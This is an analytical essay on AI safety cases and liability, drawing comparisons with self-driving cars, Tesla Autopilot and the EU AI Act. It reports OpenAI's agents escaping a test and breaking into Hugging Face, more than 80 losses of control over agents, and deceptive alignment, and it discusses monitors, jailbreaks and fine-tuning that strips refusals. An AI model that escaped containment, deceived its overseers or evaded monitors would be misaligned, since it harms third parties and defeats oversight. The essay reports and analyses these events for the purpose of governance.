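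According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on a Chinese financial news site, the safety case must cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors catch what gets through. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

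In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review when a model moves from research to staff use and again when it moves to release. Internal oversight bodies and auditors can see the cases, and OpenAI promises to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

Anthropic publishes risk reports instead. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*. Its section on misalignment is effectively a safety case, though it is not called one. The section gives an overall risk rating and, beneath it, eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and a list of limitations. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that its list of threats is sufficient. A carmaker also has to claim that its list of hazards is sufficient,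 and no test can establish this in either field.

Anthropic does revise its conclusions. In August it downgraded a verdict from its February report, as The Next Web notes, and disclosed the gap in its biology filters. 吕 adds that the same setting switched off both the filters and logging, so normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. This is a common-cause failure of the kind McDermid and colleagues warn about. A safety engineer reviewing the design might well have asked what would happen if one setting disabled both the safeguard and the check on it.

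Google DeepMind added safety cases to its framework in 2025. When a model reaches one of the critical capability levels, staff write a case that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company publishes the framework and reports on its models' test results. Many other developers have promised or done less. By December 2025, METR counted 20 companies that had agreed to publish a safety policy and 12 that had published one.

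### Not yet by a factor of two

Anthropic's August report shows what an outside reviewer can add. One of the company's early-warning thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up its research, because a developer whose models improve very fast has less time to notice a new danger. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible.

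METR read both versions. From the private figures, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

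METR also made its own estimate. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment apart from free use of the models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This figure can't be substituted for the threshold's because it compares two periods, whereas the threshold compares research with and without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

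The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the private version included doubts that the public version left out, and readers need those doubts to judge how much margin remains. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the omission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in that position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence they are given, but not whether the company left any evidence out.

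Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, but it falls far short of being able to download Waymo's crash data and repeat the analysis.

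### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York examine the developers' approach to safety cases. They note that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. But this is a reason to use safety cases for AI only if developers also adopt the methods that go with them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan find that developers mostly have not, and make four main criticisms.

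Developers write the safety case too late. The York researchers want it to cover a system's whole life, whereas Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of choices engineers made throughout development rather than because test planes didn't crash. They would ask early in development whether to filter information about weapons out of the training data, or whether to build an architecture whose reasoning people can't read.

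OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this criticism because they apply before and during reinforcement learning, but by then the developer has already chosen the architecture and trained the underlying model on text. Omitting these earlier stages has practical consequences. In October 2026, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed urged the company not to pursue developments that would make models harder to monitor.

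In the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. The missing argument might be that monitors would notice a new kind of attack within a day, that staff could withdraw the model within another day, and that little harm would occur in two days. A critic could then dispute each step. The criticism that claims lack arguments is correct about this branch, but most of the template does contain such steps, from the broad claim down to a pass mark.

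It is unclear what counts as a hazard in an AI model. Engineers distinguish a hazard, such as following too closely, from a hazardous event, such as the collision. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong learned goal is a hazard in every model or only in a superintelligent one that schemes, and who decides. Without an answer, two developers could examine the same fault and only one would record it as a hazard.

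**The thresholds leave out lesser harm.** Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This excludes harms such as a chatbot flattering a user into a delusion. Developers could reply that they handle such harms elsewhere, for example in the parts of a system card on users' wellbeing. Including smaller harms in the same case would still be useful because a company can count them, as Waymo counts minor crashes, to test its claims. It can't wait for a catastrophe to test a claim about catastrophes. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it was better evidence about containment than months without an incident.

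Including catastrophes raises a problem that Feakins and colleagues don't quite solve. They observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity seems infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. But no effort is disproportionate to an infinite gain, so a company following this principle alone could never release the model. British regulators also set upper limits on risk that industry normally can't exceed, whatever the benefit. Frontier AI would need a finite limit of this kind, such as the one Buhl and colleagues propose in their sample case.

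### The York researchers' own example

Feakins and colleagues sketch a case in Goal Structuring Notation to show how they would do it. The top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context, which could be a transport network or public access over the internet. Two problems have to be under control: output that helps with weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it knows that people are watching or training it. Somewhat simplified, the controls are:

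| Stage | Weapons-related output | Deceptive alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Filter the training data, so that harmful output falls by X% | Train the model to report its reasoning faithfully, with an improvement of X% |
| Deployment | Verify users and give the model written rules, so that a jailbreak takes over X hours of red teaming | Have another model watch for deceptive behaviour |
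| After release | Monitor the answers for harmful content | Detect unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy, compared with human reviewers |

This example is clearly better on timing, because a critic can spot a problem such as unfiltered training data before the finished model is tested. The stated context also restores something like an operational design domain (ODD), though "public access over the internet" excludes very little.

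The example does less well on the other three points. The X's are placeholders, which is reasonable in a sketch, but the example doesn't explain how large X has to be. If filtering cuts harmful output by 80%, the remaining 20% might still include the one instruction an attacker needs, so "sufficiently controlled" requires a further argument about what attackers can do with what is left. Goemans and colleagues at least compare their model with a cybersecurity apprentice. The York example also makes avoiding catastrophe its top goal, so it leaves out the same lesser harms. It classes deceptive alignment as a hazardous event, although a model's disposition looks more like a hazard by the paper's definitions. It also leaves developers to choose between two definitions of deceptive alignment.

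Recent models have also weakened some of the proposed evidence. One item is an examination of the model's internals showing that it was aware of its situation in fewer than X% of examples, but Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises tests too often for X to be small. The other evidence on deceptive alignment mostly depends on reading the model's reasoning, which AISI has found less and less informative. Presenting this evidence in a better diagram doesn't make it stronger. The researchers present their case as a foundation for later work, and it is already useful as a checklist of when to act.

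### Paper safety

Some critics doubt safety cases even in the industries that invented them. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently finished the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He used the term "paper safety" for such documents, in which a company goes through the procedure and confirms what everyone already believes.

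Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the form of a safety case encourages confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain the rest away. In hazard analysis, engineers instead start by assuming that the system can cause harm and search for how.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied a similar objection to AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He expects that developers of very capable models often won't be able to show that the risk is low, and that asking them for a safety case would push their staff towards motivated reasoning. He would rather have them compile the evidence on both sides every few months and estimate the risk, however high it is. Feakins and colleagues see this as a criticism of cases that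 developers write only to confirm a decision, and reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk from the start.

Both sides seem partly right. A good safety case and a good risk report would contain much the same evidence, but a safety case has to conclude that the model is safe enough, and a company with a release date wants that conclusion. Anthropic wrote a risk report, as Greenblatt recommends, and the public version still reached the convenient conclusion about a threshold. Replacing safety cases with risk reports therefore doesn't remove the pressure to reach a favorable conclusion.

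### Dissent, confidence and independent challenge

As one remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose a separate risk case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that the idea was originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on the danger. But the ministry's decision doesn't show that risk cases fail to find errors. OpenAI's dissent reports are in effect small risk cases, and they cost little compared with a frontier training run.

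Whether safety cases work for AI models will depend on the people who write them. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned OpenAI's executives about weak security and were told that tests had to move quickly to meet the release date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. He wrote that the company's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

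Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had helped lead its safety cases programme. Reports attributed the dismissals to alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but the effect on colleagues matters whoever is right, because employees who fear for their jobs will probably write milder dissent reports.

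Another remedy is for the writers to state how confident they are. Suppose a safety case contains eight claims that must all be true, and the writers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Depending on how the claims are connected, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. A reader who sees "95%" beside each claim may well overestimate the chance that all eight are true.

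Supporting arguments can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The claim rests on four arguments, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a reader starts at 50% and thinks each argument cuts the odds of misalignment to a third. If the arguments are independent, the probability falls to about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model behaved normally during testing, they are worth no more than one, and the probability falls only to 25%. The conclusion depends heavily on how much the arguments overlap, so readers need the developer's estimate of that overlap.

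Barrett and colleagues tried to attach confidence estimates to an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Good numbers were difficult to produce, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. They also had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the simulated experts may share the same blind spots. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway at NASA showed that earlier methods for calculating confidence could produce implausible results. Confidence estimates are therefore probably most useful for finding the weakest claim in an argument, and should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

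Independent challenge is the most promising of the three remedies because it is the only one that has demonstrably changed what the public knows about a developer's claims. Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and in November OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the first assessments. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo was to send six people for four months, but that its head of research complains OpenAI has limited them to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo's account is correct, its staff may be able to check one branch of the safety case but not whether the branches support the top claim.

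### What would make a developer's case convincing

Writing claims down in a form that others can challenge is the part of the safety case that has transferred most successfully from cars to AI models. METR could challenge "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had committed to a number. The connection to events after release has transferred less well. A carmaker's indicators can contradict its claims within weeks, but few comparable indicators exist for claims that a model isn't hiding its abilities. No outside reviewer of AI models has the power that California's DMV used when it took Waymo off the freeways.

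Developers could now begin to list, before each release, an observation that would disprove each claim in the safety case, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed sandbox. They would deposit the list with an independent body, which would publish after a year how many claims had failed and how many of those the dissent report had questioned in advance. Companies should give dissenters' objections much more weight if they had caught most of the failures. If they had caught almost none, the dissent procedure would be close to paper safety.

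Researchers could also test Leveson's and Greenblatt's objection by planting several serious flaws in the evidence on one model, then giving it to some reviewers as a safety case and to others as a neutral risk report. If reviewers found a given flaw 40% of the time in one format and 60% in the other, about 100 reviewers per format would be enough to detect the difference reliably, at a small cost for companies that spend billions on training.

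## Who answers for use outside the domain?

A safety case covers a system only under stated conditions, so an operational design domain (ODD) also divides responsibility between the system's maker and its user. If the campus shuttle hits a student on a dry road in daylight, its maker has to explain why. The university has to answer for sending the shuttle out in fog against the maker's instructions. Carmakers have disagreed about this division, mostly over Level 2 driver assistance, which a person supervises and can often switch on almost anywhere.

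### Autopilot on the wrong road

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was controlling the car at 74 mph. It wasn't designed to detect crossing traffic, and Tesla instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use it on highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of junctions. This road had junctions, but the driver could still switch Autopilot on.

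The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the trip's 37 minutes of automated driving. The car could also identify the type of road from GPS and map data, so Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable there. In 2017 the board recommended that six carmakers restrict driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for. It asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to find a way to verify that they had done so.

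The NTSB can only make recommendations. Five of the carmakers described what they would do, but Tesla never officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* does, however, quote Tesla as saying that ODD limits don't apply at Level 2 because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

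Tesla's position has some basis, since a driver may know that a straight, empty road with two junctions is safer today than a freeway in a snowstorm. But it requires drivers to know the system's limits and keep watching, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for not yielding and the Tesla's driver for not paying attention, and found that Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate contributed to the crash.

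NHTSA's position was at first closer to Tesla's. It closed its first investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and stressed that Autopilot requires the driver's full attention. It told the board that it had no plans to verify limits on use and would act if it found a defect. Seven years later it had changed its mind. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them the car hit something in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention checks.

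In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was to improve warnings and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. Tesla took some responsibility for inattentive drivers but did not accept a firm limit on where they could use Autopilot. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the request that federal agencies verify such limits.

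In April 2019 a Florida driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone, and his car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car website Electrek. The three want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the award by about $71 million. Tesla would still have to pay the smaller award for a crash that happened while the driver was looking for his phone.

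### Misuse that a maker should expect

Carmakers that follow ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, should consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver trusting the system too much or switching on a highway function in town. The standard covers misuse by careless or confused drivers but excludes cyberattacks, which have their own standard, and deliberate abuse of a function.

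NHTSA has held a similar position since 2016. It warns, in guidance the board cites, that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if its maker hasn't allowed for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take over.

Both kinds of people use a chatbot through the same text box. A patient who mistakes the hospital's booking assistant for a doctor is like the inattentive driver, and the hospital should expect him. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get a poison recipe is an attacker, and would be a matter for security engineers under ISO 21448. Yet developers can foresee jailbreaks in the ordinary sense, since people attempt them on every popular model. A rule that used the carmakers' narrow meaning of "foreseeable" would excuse developers from responsibility for one of the dangers they know most about.

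### Britain names an entity

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was distracted. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. Prosecutors still charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an attempt to settle such questions before a crash happens. A vehicle may count as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and each authorisation names an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The authorisation also covers where and in what circumstances the self-driving feature may operate, so the ODD helps determine who is legally responsible. When the car is driving itself within the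 ODD, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car prompts that person to take over and gives them enough time, they become responsible again. If a vehicle has nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator takes on duties such as responding to breakdowns.

The entity can face fines or lose its authorisation. Injured people don't have to wait for that, because under a 2018 Act the insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

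The Act wouldn't have settled the Autopilot dispute, because a driver who uses Level 2 assistance is still legally the driver. But it does make it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think the car drives itself. Most of the Act has yet to take effect. In 2025 the government brought pilots of driverless taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026, but scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027. Nobody yet knows how well the handover rule will work when a driver claims that the car's request to take over came too late.

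### A product law meets a model without a purpose

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law, like the ones for machinery and lifts. The provider of an AI system states its "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use, and that purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Khlaaf would recognise this approach, because it requires no assessment until the provider has stated a use.

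A general-purpose model doesn't fit. If its developer states no particular purpose, the law has nothing to classify, and if the developer states "answering questions", that covers both recipes and nerve agents. An early compromise among EU governments would have put most of the burden on whoever gave the model a high-risk purpose. Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the European Parliament asked for duties on the model itself. The final Act, from 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with two layers of duties:

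| Which models | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |

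The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Its safety chapter applies only to the second row. A developer that signs must write a safety framework and assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also set limits on acceptable risk, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten.

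Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The duties in the AI Act bind all of them, but a company that hasn't signed the code must show in some other way that it complies.

The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any outside reviewer of AI models has had, but the Commission has had them for only four months.

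### The hospital, its supplier and the public weights

Under the Act, the hospital's assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only books appointments, but systems for triaging emergency patients are. If the hospital has the assistant sort messages by urgency, which is a sensible response to the man with chest pain, the hospital may become the provider of a high-risk system. The developer never intended the model for triage, so the provider's duties would fall on the hospital, and the developer would owe it enough information to carry them out. This division seems right, although it could discourage a cautious hospital from adding a useful safeguard.

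The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on old messages might use 10²⁰, which is 200,000 times less than the threshold. This rule spares small companies a pointless burden, but compute is a poor measure of danger because a little fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

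If the developer has published the weights, even a regulator with every power in the Act can't undo the release. Waymo can recall a fleet it owns, and Tesla can send new software to its customers' cars, but the developer can only post a corrected model and ask people to switch. If 100,000 people have downloaded the old version and 99% of them replace it, 1,000 will still have it, including anyone who wanted the dangerous ability that the correction removed.

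The Act exempts many open models from the documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. That makes sense, because once a developer publishes a model, only the people running copies of it can prevent harm, and some of those people cause the harm themselves.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was using a product at the time. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

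California sued on November 16, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, removed safeguards for the tests, and used an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

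In its suit against OpenAI, California relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

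That reply may help OpenAI against the charge that it was unusually reckless, but it makes it harder to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. If every lab knew that agents might escape, so did OpenAI. The company's better argument is that the agents used a vulnerability nobody had known about. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A carmaker that tests a car without working brakes on public roads can't defend itself by saying that nobody predicted where it would crash.

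The 80 incidents could matter a great deal, depending on when OpenAI learned of them. If it knew of 30 before July, the break-in was about as surprising to it as another inattentive driver was to Tesla in 2019. If it found nearly all of them afterwards, while searching its old logs, they are evidence of poor monitoring more than of a known danger. Those dates may take a while to emerge. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

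The case also exposes a gap in laws designed for products. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Its drafters probably didn't consider whether that exception covers a sealed test that accidentally reaches the real world.

### Maker or deployer?

California's suit can't show how to divide blame between a maker and a customer, because OpenAI was both. How to divide blame for ordinary products is still unsettled.

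The case for holding the maker answerable is that it knows the system best and can correct every copy it controls. It also writes the limits, and if it never answers for what happens outside them, it can advertise a system broadly and define its domain narrowly. In NHTSA's view, the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, whatever the manual said. Design also matters, and NHTSA found Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with few restrictions on use. It couldn't compare crash rates fairly, because Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically while most rivals rely on customer complaints.

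The case for holding the deployer answerable is that only the deployer knows the setting. The hospital can read its patients' messages and put a nurse on duty, while the developer may not even know the hospital exists. Even Tesla, with its connected cars, mostly learned of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes American police record. If developers had to pay for every phishing email or misused translation their models produced, they might sell only to large customers they could supervise. Deliberate misuse is also the user's choice, unlike a driver's lapse of attention.

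One way to choose between the developer and the deployer is to compare what each would have to spend to fix the problem. Suppose the model misses heart attacks when patients describe them indirectly, and 5,000 clinics use it. If the developer could fix this for $2 million, while a workaround would cost each clinic $20,000, or $100 million in total, the developer should pay. But if the model fails at only one clinic because patients there use a local word for chest pain, that clinic should fix it, since it can add the word to a list in an afternoon.

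From December 9, 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product. An injured person will be able to claim compensation for a defect from the maker of the finished product or of the defective component, without proving carelessness. A hospital's supplier could count as a component maker. Courts will consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

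American states are suing under older laws. Boone reports that at least eight had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users when California filed its case. Florida's June 2026 suit includes a strict liability claim, which likewise doesn't depend on carelessness, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A month later, Florida's attorney general told the court in the Tesla case that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That position is compatible with the suit against OpenAI, though OpenAI's lawyers will presumably cite it.

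Judgments in these cases will decide who pays, but they may not identify who could have prevented the harm. To find that out, an independent investigator would have to collect a few hundred serious incidents from products built on general-purpose models and check whether each failure had appeared in other products on the same model, and who knew about it beforehand. If most failures recurred across products and the developer had seen them, the law should put most of the burden on developers. If most came from one company's data, instructions or missing nurse, the law should put most of the burden on deployers, and regulators should focus on hospitals rather than models.

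## What happens when a general-purpose model is put in a car

A carmaker is better placed than a hospital to restrict a general-purpose model to its intended use. The carmaker already writes an operational design domain (ODD) and a safety case, employs people to look for hazards, and decides which parts of the car the model can access. If specifying the intended use can make a general-purpose model safe in any setting, it should do so in a car.

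### From conversation to control

Most of these models talk to the people in the car. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT features to their voice assistants and that BMW has announced something similar. Google planned to replace its older assistant with its Gemini model in Android Auto and in cars with built-in Google software by September 4, according to 蕃新聞's *谷歌 Gemini AI 進駐 Waymo 自駕車 化身智慧語音助理提升乘車體驗* (2026).

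Waymo has put Gemini in the Ojai, its purpose-built robotaxi, which opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Passengers can ask Gemini to change the music or temperature, tell them about a building they pass, or have the car pull over. According to Gangwar (2026, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*), Gemini can't control the car's movement or route and doesn't receive live driving data. When a passenger asks to pull over, the separate driving system decides when and where to stop. Waymo hasn't disclosed which version of Gemini it uses, how quickly Gemini responds or how much of it runs in the cloud, according to 钟 (2026, *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验*).

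Other systems deal more directly with driving. LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, explains in words why a car turns. Researchers at Volkswagen have tested whether general-purpose models can identify a car's driving conditions from camera images. In Talk2Drive, an open-source research system from Purdue University, a language model turns a spoken request such as "slow down" into a command that operates the vehicle.

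### Assessing a part before anyone knows its use

Suppliers have long sold carmakers parts without knowing which car the parts would end up in. ISO 26262, the industry's standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about how carmakers will use the part and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions hold. Each carmaker then checks that its car fits the assumptions.

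One of the York engineers who wrote *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* advised on a flat electric motor of this kind. A carmaker might fit one to every wheel, one to each rear wheel, one to the rear axle alone, or one to each front wheel and another to the rear axle. The same fault has different effects in these layouts. If a motor driving one wheel seizes, it pulls the car sideways, but if a motor driving the axle seizes, it slows both wheels. McDermid and colleagues found it harder to cover all the possible uses than to analyse an actual design.

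The motor turned the wheels in each of its few possible layouts. A general-purpose model might select music in one car and choose which lane to drive in in another, and its developer may have made no assumptions about cars. McDermid and colleagues consider analysing an element out of context to be conceptually similar to a developer's evaluations. However, a motor's supplier can give the carmaker a maximum torque to design around, while a score on a reasoning test doesn't provide a comparable limit.

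### What the car standards ask of machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and the standard on intended functionality to AI in road vehicles. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive requirements from the AI's function, the safety duties that the vehicle's design assigns to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and any weaknesses found in operation (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). They must also check the quality and coverage of the training data and monitor the AI on the road, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

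This suits a model with one narrow job. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standard to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. A carmaker could require, for instance, that the estimate never be more than five percentage points too high, and test for that. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets like this one. According to the paper, nobody has done so even for Level 3 driving systems. Setting such targets is harder still for an assistant that can discuss anything.

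York's own method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), leads engineers through a safety case for a trained model. McDermid and colleagues place it in the part of their modular safety case that covers models built for a specific purpose. For the campus shuttle, its steps would work out roughly as follows:

| AMLAS step | A pedestrian detector the maker trains | A general-purpose model the maker rents |
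| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Detect people early enough to stop from 25 mph | Possible once the maker has stated the task |
| Requirements | Set detection rates, including in rain and at dusk | Possible for a few fixed outputs, hard for free conversation |
| Data | Show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The supplier chose the data, for other purposes |
| Training | Justify the type of model and its settings | Only the supplier can do this |
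| Verification | Test on images kept out of training | Possible, but the test material may have been in the training data |
| Deployment | Test the detector in the shuttle | Possible, until the supplier changes the model |

The data and training steps assume that someone built the model for this task. A carmaker that rents a model lacks the evidence these steps would provide, so it has to compensate through its tests and the design of the rest of the car.

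Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, address engineers who want to use closed models in settings such as clinics and self-driving cars. They review what the AI safety literature can offer and sort the open problems into upstream and downstream ones, building on the BIG argument from York. They conclude that the way developers make these models can be more complex than established, context-specific methods were designed to handle.

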